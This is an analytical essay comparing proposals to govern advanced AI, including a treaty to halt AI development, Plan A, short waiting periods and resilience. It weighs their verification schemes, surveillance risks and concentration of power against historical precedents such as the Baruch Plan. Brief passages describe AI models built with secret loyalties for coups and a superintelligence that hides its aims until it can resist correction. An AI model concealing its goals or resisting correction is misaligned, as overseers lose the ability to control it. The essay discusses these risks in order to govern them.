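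The power to stop projects abroad is the most drastic. Scher and colleagues' draft defines any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A member with credible evidence of such an attempt may sabotage the project by hacking, seize its chips or bomb them, even if the host country never joined. The draft allows force only as a last resort, requires the attacker to publish its reasons and the conditions on which it will stop, and forbids conquest and regime change. The council reviews each attack afterwards but decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

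The research ban gives governments power over individuals. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in organisations that worry them. The ban also covers funding, teaching and publishing forbidden work. In a separate post, MIRI's governance team writes that researchers who break these rules should risk arrest even if they move to a country outside the agreement. The team also proposes paying for former AI developers to take up safer research.

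Some of these powers are much easier to undo than others. Inspectors can leave, and a legislature can repeal a licensing rule. But a shut-off mechanism inside a chip lasts as long as the chip does, and a government that has compiled a list of researchers can keep a copy.

### Krier's objection and the existing powers of government

Séb Krier, who also objects to Plan A as planning, thinks it focuses on the wrong threat. Plan A is meant to stop AI companies from centralising power, but he argues that the worst horrors of the past came more often from the state than from commerce. Devices that tap a data centre's network, and the ability to shut down 90 percent of the world's training compute, would be useful to a repressive government. Krier complains that the inspections are "basically designed to detect defection from the plan, rather than prevent abuse". An inspector could confirm that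 every chip is running permitted work without learning whether the government is using that work to spy on its opponents.

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that the American government already has most of this power. It can find out what happens inside a data centre if it wants to. The president can direct companies' production under the Defense Production Act, or stop a model's release with export controls. The public cannot see how officials make such decisions, so the response argues that network taps and published research would spread power by showing everyone else what the government can already see.

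A 2026 case supports part of this reply. The US government temporarily banned Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, because it feared that hackers and terrorists would use it, and allowed it back only after Anthropic promised more safeguards. But one reader of the exchange pointed out that a president who tries to take control of a company today uses a lot of political capital and may lose in court. Permanent taps and switches would make taking control easier and quicker, increasing the government's practical power even if its legal power stayed the same. One author conceded that Plan A would involve governments more deeply in AI than they are now, and that this is a drawback for anyone who expects them to handle it badly.

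*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares Plan A's chip rules to American rules on addictive medicines. Drug factories register and accept inspections, pharmacies prove their stock is secure, and doctors can look up each sale in a state database. This annoys doctors and patients but has not produced a dictatorship. The post estimates that the rules would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden. It adds that in January 2026 the Trump administration quietly adopted rules requiring chipmakers to verify their customers' identities and the physical security of the sites holding the chips.

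The comparison works well for registration and inspection but less well for the shut-off switches, since no foreign government can halt every American pharmacy at once. Chip rules might also spread to ordinary devices. Plan A estimates that 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, linked together, could train one frontier model. If production of consumer devices were on track to roughly double, governments might have to tax the devices or make manufacturers redesign the chips.

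### Surveillance of AI use

1a3orn is more worried about government access to the data passing through the chips. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, people use AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns, so a government that can see what AI systems are doing can see most economic and political activity. Plan A would put monitoring devices on the data centres' cables, where officials could in principle see the traffic unencrypted. 1a3orn compares this to giving the government physical access to every file on everyone's computer.

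Plan A does offer some privacy through zero data retention, which means that the AI provider stores neither the user's request nor the answer. But 1a3orn points out that the guarantee covers relatively weak models and very little of the compute. The plan caps it at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Another 100 million could run under a weaker, probabilistic guarantee, and 100 billion under none. If the world reached all three caps, the fully private share would be:

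10⁵ / (10⁵ + 10⁸ + 10¹¹) ≈ 0.000001

That is one chip in a million. The share of conversations that are private could be much larger, because a chat needs far less computation than designing a factory. Still, if a billion people relied on the private chips, each chip would have to serve 10,000 people.

The privacy guarantee is also easy to remove. Each country can punish the other for secretly training a model, but neither has a similar way to punish the other for reading its own citizens' conversations. 1a3orn expects governments to drop the privacy rules and keep the rest.

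A Plan A author replied that the alternatives would probably be worse for privacy, and that the plan would still work with a much larger private share. Another reader doubted that the plan would change much, since the government can already obtain conversations held on large companies' servers. Companies also monitor users. After a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that about a dozen employees had earlier debated whether to report the killer's messages to the police.

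These replies understate one change. Officials who want stored conversations now normally have to give the company a legal reason, and the company can refuse or go to court. Direct access to the hardware would let officials bypass the company. Plan A's ban on new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would remove another protection. Few people use such models for privacy, but everyone else can switch to them if a government begins to abuse its access. 1a3orn compares this to strong encryption, which protects people who have never needed it. The ban may remove less protection than it seems to, because companies might stop giving away models that cost billions of dollars to train anyway.

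### The neighbouring plan in which the enforcers keep power

One commenter on 1a3orn's critique argued that any plan that deals with AI risk and shares power has a similar alternative that deals with the risk equally well but leaves the power with the people who carry it out. Those people will prefer the alternative. "Plan A without the privacy rules" is one example. The post on Astral Codex Ten gives another, in which a less idealistic government bans open-weight models but never makes companies publish their research.

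The argument seems too strong, because it applies to every constitution. Generals could keep the power a state gives them for its defence, yet in many countries they obey civilians, partly because they need other people's cooperation. Obedient AI systems could replace that cooperation. If they did the inspecting, the policing and much of the fighting, the neighbouring plan would become easier to carry out each year.

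A Plan A author replied that power can be concentrated to different degrees, and that several governments, some of them real democracies, would be far better than one global dictator. 1a3orn doubted that other democracies would have much say, since China would object to being outvoted, and concluded that only a complete halt could avoid concentrating power. That favours MIRI's approach, because its enforcers would at least not control increasingly powerful AI while they enforced the rules. But for decades they would still hold the power to search, arrest and bomb.

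### Concentration of power without an agreement

Scher and colleagues accept some risk of authoritarian abuse to avoid a race. They attribute this risk to the centralised chips, the monitoring of training and the tracking of researchers. They expect that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people would control an obedient superintelligence, with little public oversight.

Power is still fairly widely spread. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that more than two billion people live in electoral democracies and that no company earns as much as 1 percent of the world's income. But if millions of AI systems replaced human workers, most people would lose the economic and political influence that comes from their work being needed.

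In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and two colleagues at Forethought describe three ways a small group could take advantage of this. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. A company's staff could build a secret loyalty into a model that an army later relies on. A few insiders could have sole use of an AI system far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy and weapons design. All three could happen without a treaty, and a race makes the last one more likely because it rewards whoever gets ahead.

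Plan A's open research would help most against secret loyalties, and the plan should also make sole access less likely. The AI Futures Project predicts that under Plan A about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute in 2035. The plan protects much less against a president who puts obedient AI systems in charge of the army, since those systems could comply with every rule in the agreement. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* adds that the plan overlooks the possibility that AI will concentrate power further in China's party-state.

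Krier has himself described both dangers, in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025). The paper borrows the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only where state and society are both strong. Advanced AI could push a country out of the corridor, towards either a despotic state that watches everyone or a state too weak to restrain private groups that have powerful AI.

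Which danger is greater depends largely on how soon superintelligence would otherwise arrive. The agreement creates its enforcement powers at the start, whereas the race concentrates power to this extreme degree only if the technology works as its builders hope. People who expect superintelligence within three years have good reason to accept the inspectors, while those who expect it in 30 years, or never, would be accepting a definite loss of liberty to avoid one they consider distant or imaginary. The dangers can also add up, because if the agreement collapsed after five years, the race would resume between governments that now knew where every large group of chips was and how to switch it off.

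### Whether governments give emergency powers back

In 1973 a Senate committee reported that the United States had been in a declared national emergency continuously since 1933, though hardly anyone had noticed. Four declarations were in force, including one from the banking crisis of the Depression and one from the Korean War. Together, the four activated about 470 provisions of federal law.

Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended the powers that rested on the old declarations. Under the act, a new emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress could originally end one by a vote of both houses, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about a different law, that Congress could not use such votes to override the executive. Since then the president has been able to veto a resolution to end an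 emergency, and Congress needs a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto.

A president who holds emergency powers also decides whether to keep them. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors renewed it every year for more than four decades. Dozens of other emergencies have accumulated. When Congress voted in 2019 to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, he vetoed the resolution. There are exceptions. In 2023, President Biden signed a resolution that ended the Covid-19 emergency.

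The committee's report is a warning about how powers persist, but many of the lasting American emergencies were declared to impose narrow sanctions on foreign governments or groups, and the country remained a democracy throughout. In a more worrying study of 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney found that democracy was 75 percent more likely to erode during a state of emergency. The wars and crises that led to the emergencies may explain part of this link, and some leaders may already have been planning to weaken democracy when they declared one.

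Restrictions on research can also last a long time. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen worked it out alone. The rule is still in force 80 years later, though Congress loosened it in 1954 to allow a civilian nuclear industry. The government also treated strong encryption as a military product until 1996, which held back private development of a technology that now protects ordinary bank accounts. The atomic rule arguably lasted because nuclear weapons remained dangerous, so the encryption rule is a better example of a restriction that did growing harm and still took many years to remove.

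### Safeguards and what they leave uncovered

*Split custody* means that no single authority can use a power alone. How well it works depends on whether one keyholder can act or several must agree. As an illustration, suppose that over some period each keyholder has a 10 percent chance of wanting to shut down the chips for a bad reason, and a 30 percent chance of refusing to do so in a real emergency. If they decide independently, the risks are:

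| Who can shut the chips down | Wrongful shutdown | No shutdown in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 19% | 9% |
| Both of two together | 1% | 51% |
| Any two of three | 3% | 22% |

Plan A resembles the first row, and the MIRI council resembles the second. The third row needs a third keyholder, which both governments would resist, though it otherwise looks like a sensible compromise. The calculation fails if the keyholders collude. The two governments have good reason to stop each other from building superintelligence in secret, but much less reason to stop each other from spying on their own citizens or bullying smaller countries.

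*Courts* could hear complaints from companies and individuals, and one of Plan A's supplements suggests them as a backstop. Friedman points out that an American president could not impose the plan alone, because Congress controls spending, judges protect property and the Senate must consent to treaties. Courts have sometimes acted quickly, as when the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman within two months of his seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War. But in 1944 the same court upheld the forced removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. It has never decided whether the secrecy rule for nuclear information violates free speech, because the government dropped the leading case in 1979. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, and the MIRI draft's complaints procedure is open only to member governments. A company in a country outside the agreement would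 have no obvious court to turn to if its data centre were attacked.

*Published decisions* would let outsiders check whether a regulator had banned a method because it was dangerous or because a favoured company wanted a rival stopped. Plan A does well here because the research behind each decision would be public, but model weights and much of the training data would stay hidden, and people in China could not safely criticise their regulators. Publication is harder under a halt. The MIRI draft forbids publishing banned research, so people who think officials have banned something harmless may be unable to show anyone the evidence.

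*Privacy guarantees* are most reliable when the equipment limits what officials can learn. Verifiers could build monitors that report only whether a chip is training a model, and let both governments and independent engineers examine the design. Such monitors would protect people from casual snooping and from the rival power. They would protect people less from their own government, which could install a second tap or order AI companies to keep copies. Competition might help, but only where governments let their citizens use foreign AI, because a company could then attract customers from other countries by proving that it kept nothing.

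## Whether this is modesty or grand design under another name

In July 2026 Séb Krier published nine objections to Plan A, which he called an "administrative utopia". He wrote that government strategies usually leave plenty of options open, while Plan A reads like a step-by-step guide worked out from first principles. He complained that this leaves too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that a slowdown would leave more room, but it uses "trial and error" in a different sense from Krier's.

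### Two kinds of trial and error

Krier means the ordinary process in which many companies, customers, researchers and lawmakers try things at once and drop whatever fails, without anyone choosing the experiments in advance. He thinks people learn about a technology by developing it, and that they would be far worse off now if they had paused at GPT-2, a much weaker OpenAI model from 2019.

Plan A proposes repeated attempts to align and regulate AI before people hand over control to it. Companies would try different methods, regulators would ban only the most obviously dangerous ones, and outsiders could read the results. Plan A accepts that a pause at GPT-2 would have been a mistake, so it proposes pausing much later. For some limits it also proposes tradable permits, so that trading determines who uses the allowance.

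Plan A would include many trials, but the plan itself could be tried only once, with no second world without it for comparison. If the swapped data centres or the published research turned out badly, governments could not drop them as easily as a company drops a failed product. One reader of the exchange made a milder version of this point, saying that compulsory openness might give policymakers more room to adjust, but that it is also "a very big upfront change" and someone could reasonably think it fixes too much at the start.

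Krier's alternative has the same weakness, since nobody can rerun a race to superintelligence either. He relies on a forecast that AI will spread through the economy fairly slowly and that no sudden, uncontrollable leap will occur. One of Plan A's authors thinks the dispute depends entirely on whether superintelligence is real. That seems too simple, because a reader replied that they distrusted the plan partly because they firmly believed in superintelligence.

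The authors also quote Eisenhower's remark that plans are worthless but planning is everything, and compare their work to the planning of the Normandy landings. This is a good argument for planning but an odd model for trial and error, because the Allies could not have soon repeated a failed invasion.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

The closest precedent for a proposal of this size is the American plan to put atomic energy under international control. It began with a March 1946 report by a State Department committee, written mainly by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The committee thought that inspectors alone could not prevent cheating. It wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant, so that anyone else seen doing such work would obviously be breaking the rules. The authority would spread its plants among several countries,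 so that no country would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed. Plan A swaps data centres for the same reason.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he insisted that no country should be able to veto a violator's punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working. Yet he also said, more modestly, that the line between dangerous and harmless activities was "not hard and fast" and that the authority should keep re-examining it as people made new discoveries.

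Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. The veto would stay, and each country would punish its own offenders. In December ten countries voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was understood as a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed. One was the order of the stages, which would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium and facilities early, while the United States went on making bombs and could still abandon the process. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, its secret scientific progress and uranium reserves, and that his government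 was asking to see both before deciding whether to play.

Inspection was another problem. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that could have reassured the American government without the Soviet government seeing it as a threat to its existence. Neither government wanted a deal very much. Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years. Documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin followed the negotiations closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable.

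The clause on the veto made matters worse, and Time reported that delegates privately called it "unrealistic". It probably had no strategic value, since war was the only real sanction against a great power, whatever the voting rules.

The plan contained two technical mistakes that would have mattered even if the Soviet Union had accepted it. Its designers thought uranium was rare, but by the 1950s prospectors had found so much that nobody could have controlled all the mines, as Summerscales (2026) explains in *The Race to Nonproliferation*. The committee also hoped to supply power stations with "denatured" fuel that nobody could turn into a weapon, which is technically impossible. The authority would have had to use Baruch's revision clause almost at once, while its two most important members distrusted each other.

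Governments settled for smaller measures, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, which inspects nuclear plants but does not own them. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) tentatively suggests that for AI, too, partial and targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. But the smaller nuclear measures did not stop the arms race, which had produced well over 50,000 nuclear weapons by the mid-1980s, and some of them backfired. According to Summerscales, an American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology in return for promises not to build bombs helped countries such as India and Pakistan, which later built them.

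Some differences between AI and nuclear weapons make an AI agreement easier, and others make it harder. Zaidi and Dafoe think that today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did, and that their interests are less directly opposed. But the nuclear supply chain was easier to watch, and a country that can already retaliate after any attack gains little from more warheads. Nobody has found a similar point of diminishing returns for AI, so a country that cheated on an AI agreement might keep gaining from it.

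### Niebuhr on world government and on acting anyway

Reinhold Niebuhr (1945), writing in *The Atomic Issue* as governments were making these choices, doubted that countries could outlaw the bomb. Inspectors would have to search every physics laboratory, every mine and almost every type of factory, which "would accentuate mutual mistrust", and a report of cheating might start the war everyone feared. He also doubted that a world government could control the great powers. He thought it would be easier to build an authority over ten countries of roughly equal strength than over two, because no constitution could create a power greater than both.

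In his 1949 essay *The Illusion of World Government*, Niebuhr made the general argument that people cannot create a government simply by deciding to have one, and that a government has only a limited ability to create the community it governs. He held that citizens obey laws mainly because they already share some sense of what is just. In his view, a police force can deal with a minority who refuse, but it cannot hold together two halves of a world that reject each other's authority. He added that he knew of no peoples who had formed a community because they feared one another, though many had united against a common enemy.

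American and Chinese leaders have something like a common enemy if they mainly fear a superintelligence that nobody controls. But if each mainly fears that the other will get an obedient superintelligence first, they are in the same position as the United States and the Soviet Union in 1946. Supporters of an agreement usually appeal to both fears, but only the first gives the two countries the kind of shared interest that Niebuhr thought could bind people together.

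Neither the MIRI agreement nor Plan A would create a world government, and both would let the United States and China refuse a decision. Niebuhr would probably have preferred this to Baruch's approach. Moore (2020) argues in *Niebuhr on the UN, Globalization, and the Potential for National Transcendence* that Niebuhr valued the Security Council veto because it let the great powers cooperate where they agreed and blocked action where they did not. The alternative MIRI draft takes the same risk as Baruch did, because it would let a majority set new limits over American or Chinese objections.

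Niebuhr's sense of the limits of American power did not lead him to recommend detachment, as Providence (2020), a journal on Christianity and foreign policy, points out. In the same article in which he rejected inspection, he wrote that "a very radical step is necessary" if civilization was to survive. He suggested that the United States offer to share the secret of the bomb, or simply publish it, and reopen all its disputes with the Soviet Union. He expected other countries to work out the secret within eighteen months to three years anyway, so the United States would lose little. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb almost four years later, sooner than most American planners expected.

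This offer resembles Plan A's demand that companies publish their research, and it has the same political weakness. Niebuhr admitted that no government would dare to make such an offer. He observed that people react less to ultimate dangers than to "immediate resentments and frictions".

A few months later Niebuhr was recommending acts that were "more immediate and modest" than world government. Lovin notes in *Grand Illusions and Modest Proposal* that one possibility Niebuhr mentioned was handing America's knowledge of the bomb to some kind of world judicial body. To Lovin, this now seems as mythical as world government itself. But if a Christian realist could count it as modest, he was judging modesty by whether a step started from existing powers and fears, not by its size. In 1942 Niebuhr had already criticised both the idealists who planned a single world government and the realists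 who doubted that one was possible.

Niebuhr also supported the war against Hitler and, later, nuclear deterrence. Those were forceful steps under great uncertainty, but neither needed the enemy's consent. A verified halt to AI development would need a rival's help from the start. His example therefore supports bold action by a country alone or with its allies more clearly than it supports a bargain with a rival. It is also only an example, and he was often wrong. Lovin recalls that he once expected German business leaders to restrain Hitler's foreign ambitions.

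### How far verification can replace trust

Supporters of an AI agreement can answer Niebuhr that governments do not need to trust each other if they can check. A simple model shows how far this goes. Let S be what a country gains by staying in an agreement and obeying it. Let C be its gain from cheating undetected, L its loss if the others catch it, p the probability that they do, and X what it would gain by leaving openly. The country keeps the agreement only if both of these hold:

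S > (1 − p)C − pL

S > X

If S is 10, C is 50 and L is 30, the first condition holds whenever p is above one half, so good inspections can deter cheating. But if the country pulls ahead in AI a few years later and leaving becomes worth 15, even perfect inspections will not keep it in. Inspections help with the second condition only indirectly, because a country that can see its rival obeying has less to fear from staying. Beyond that, the parties have to share the gains differently or make leaving less attractive.

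Friedman makes the same objection to Plan A in political terms. The plan attracts China by giving its companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Better sensors will not make a deal possible if no division of the gains suits both governments. Governments would still have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring equipment, each side's first declaration of how many chips it owns, and the rival's promise not to use inspections for spying.

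The Cold War shows that rivals can verify and keep limited agreements. Satellites, seismic sensors and air sampling eventually let each side monitor much of the other's nuclear activity from a distance, which eased their old dispute over inspectors. The two powers never became a community, but they kept several limited treaties for years because both still wanted them.

Those treaties mostly set limits that people could count or detect, and an AI agreement that only counted chips would need little more trust than they did. Plan A and the MIRI agreement would both require officials to decide together which research is too dangerous. Niebuhr's objection applies much more strongly to them, because such decisions need a good deal of shared judgement.

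### The rule that protects the other rules

A policy of keeping everything revisable leads to a regress. Suppose people want to keep open the choice of whether to build superintelligence, so they adopt a rule that stops any company from settling it alone. The rule doesn't protect that choice very well if the next government can easily repeal it. They could add a second rule about who may repeal the first, but somebody could repeal that too. Eventually they must rely on something that nobody can easily change. William MacAskill accepts this in his essay for Forethought, where he asks for a wide choice of futures and also for structures "that cannot be easily overturned".

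Constitutions face the same problem. Germany's 1949 constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. Its drafters had seen a German parliament vote to let Hitler rule without parliament. But the clause works only while judges, officials and voters are willing to uphold it, so the constitution ultimately depends on a community rather than a final rule, much as Niebuhr would have expected.

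Revisability is a matter of degree, so the regress does not defeat the middle course. Drafters can make a protective rule hard to change without making it permanent, keep it short, and have it protect a procedure for deciding rather than a particular result. But they cannot honestly claim that the arrangement leaves everything open.

In Baruch's plan, the MIRI agreement and Plan A, the policy is easier to change than the list of people who control it. Baruch would have let officials redraw the line between safe and dangerous work, but only within an authority that no government could veto. The MIRI agreement lets the council adjust the limits on training, but the halt has no end date. Under Plan A, governments could bargain over almost any rule, but they could not easily renegotiate where the data centres stand or who can destroy them.

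Supporters can reply that a temporary ban still closes off fewer options than the race does, because a government can lift a ban but nobody may be able to undo the creation of a superintelligence. This is a good reply if the people in charge are willing to lift the ban when the time comes. If they are not, the ban becomes irreversible too, though probably less deadly than a superintelligence.

### A middle course through resilience

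The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan set out a rival middle course in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to remake society and people who defend the status quo. They consider AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of change in people and organisations will determine how fast it affects society. They propose reforming institutions and building resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

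Narayanan and Kapoor argued for resilience in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They thought restricting powerful AI to a few hands would be hard to enforce as its costs fell, and would make society depend on those few never failing. A resilient society instead protects what an attacker or a faulty system could damage. For example, a government could guard against AI-assisted hacking by paying engineers to repair widely used software, and against engineered diseases by requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

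Building resilience is much closer to Lindblom's advice than a treaty is. Thousands of organisations can work on it without waiting for China or for each other, and most of the measures would be worth having even if AI progress slowed down. People could also drop the measures that failed.

The main disagreement is about where the bottleneck lies. Hospitals, banks and ministries adopt new technology slowly, which gives institutions some time to adapt. An AI company that uses its own models for AI research does not have to wait for them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it ends in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. If choosing good research directions is mostly open-ended work, automated research may run into limits that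 people have time to notice. If AI can learn that judgement too, slow adoption elsewhere will offer little protection.

Resilience also works only if society survives the first serious failure. That is a reasonable assumption for hacking, fraud, unemployment and many biological attacks, but a poor one for a superintelligence that hides its aims until it can resist correction. So resilience depends on a forecast just as much as a treaty does, although it requires far less power.

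### Four tests

A proposal is more modest if it forbids dangerous steps without prescribing where society should end up. It is also more modest if it would remain tolerable even if the forecasts behind it were wrong, if the people who live under it can change it, and if it doesn't depend on one large, untried move. The table applies these four tests to the MIRI agreement, Plan A, the 60-to-90-day waits that Dario Amodei proposed, and resilience.

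| Test | MIRI agreement | Plan A | Amodei's waiting periods | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it only forbid steps? | Mostly, but it sets no test for when the halt should end | No. It also lays out a path to superintelligence in 2040 | Yes. It delays one use of a new model | It forbids little and sets no destination |
| Does it survive wrong forecasts? | Poorly if the danger is small, or if powerful AI soon needs few chips | Partly. Governments can adjust the pace, but the extra chips are dangerous if the deal fails | Well if AI is fairly safe, badly if safety needs years | Well if harms are survivable, badly if control fails suddenly |
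| Can the people subject to it change it? | The United States and China can, together. Others have little say | The two governments can. Outsiders can criticise but hardly vote | Americans can, through Congress. Foreigners cannot | Largely, through ordinary politics, though companies still choose what to build |
| Does it avoid relying on one untried move? | No. It needs a worldwide halt, though governments could build up to it | No. It needs a deal between rivals, preferably with chips that each can destroy | Yes. Anthropic is already trying a shorter wait | Yes, since it consists of many separate measures |

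Plan A does worst on the first test, though its supporters have a partial defence. Astral Codex Ten describes the scenario as a year-by-year account of a "best-of-all-possible-worlds", in which America makes only good choices. But Daniel Kokotajlo also meant it as a minimum standard, so that voters could ask whether a politician's proposal would turn out at least as well. A detailed story helps here because critics can find faults in it that they would miss in a vague promise. It becomes a blueprint only if governments treat its details as commitments.

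No proposal passes the second test in every case. A long halt forgoes the most benefit if the danger was exaggerated, and short waits achieve the least if it was not. Plan A could also fail if AI advances too fast for its timetable. One reader of Mowshowitz's introduction to the plan thought developers could not spend years running millions of AI systems as good as top human experts without accidentally producing superintelligence. If so, the late pause the plan relies on would have to come earlier, when researchers would learn less from it.

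On the third test, the status quo compares less favorably than Krier suggests. A Kenyan or a Brazilian would have almost no say under the MIRI agreement or Plan A, but they already have almost no say in what a few American and Chinese companies build. An agreement would at least involve governments, some of which voters can remove. It would also give two of those governments new powers over everyone else, so the gain in accountability would go mostly to Americans.

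The fourth test is hardest on the treaties. Plan A's authors have loosened its dependence on single parts. One of them wrote in the discussion of *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that full research transparency is not essential and that the plan could work with a weaker version. It still needs the deal itself. Friedman reports that individual authors give Plan A only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. Their roughly even odds of a breakdown in the first ten years come, more exactly, to 48 percent. Taken together, these figures put the chance that governments both adopt it and keep it working for a decade at between about 2 and 8 percent:

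0.03 × 0.52 ≈ 0.02

0.15 × 0.52 ≈ 0.08

Recommending a plan with odds like that can be sensible if every alternative is worse, but a government should not neglect its other precautions while it waits for such a plan.

Amodei's waiting periods do well on most of the tests, largely because they do so little. They would delay the most dangerous systems by months, but making those systems safe may take many years. A proposal can be modest in its political aims and still rely on very optimistic assumptions about how easily people will solve alignment.

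### Where the relabelling objection succeeds

Anyone who claims that a treaty would leave every future open can fairly be accused of presenting a grand design as modesty. A treaty would close off early superintelligence, and with it some people's only chance of a cure. It would also settle for years who may decide what happens next. The accusation is fairest against Plan A, which describes permit markets, limits on robots, the location of data centres and the year people hand over control. Regulators could experiment a great deal within that framework, but the public would have no comparable chance to test the framework itself.

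The objection fails when critics treat the size of a step as proof that its purpose is utopian. Popper warned against remaking society as a whole, and a government that forbids one dangerous activity is not doing that, however firmly it acts. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere without prescribing how people should live. The MIRI agreement is further from what Popper opposed than its severity suggests. It would still affect many more people than the test ban did, because companies use advanced chips for many ordinary purposes.

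Critics are also wrong if they assume that there is no grand design without a treaty. The companies building superintelligence have very ambitious plans for society, and nobody outside them has voted on those plans either. Krier can answer that competitors, customers and courts restrain a company more than anyone would restrain two governments acting together. That is true of most products, but it would stop being true if one company built a system that none of them could control any longer.

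The comparison with the Marxists' provisional dictatorship remains serious, but treaty designers could address it by adding restraints that the Marxists left out, such as an expiry date, votes for other countries and a court that citizens can use. Each would also make the agreement easier to end or obstruct, so people who most fear an early end will want few of them. The MIRI draft's unlimited duration is consistent with that fear, but it weakens any claim that the drafters are merely keeping options open.

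The Baruch Plan suggests one further restraint. Its early stages would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its secrets and the United States to give up very little, so the plan depended on whether Washington would complete the later ones. Governments could instead arrange an AI agreement so that each stage benefits both sides even if the next never comes. Friedman recommends starting in roughly this way, with crisis hotlines, mutual notifications, shared tests for specific catastrophic abilities and concessions that either side can withdraw. These steps would probably meet the condition now. Data centres built close to a rival's territory would not, because the government that built them would be worse off if the rest of the agreement never followed.
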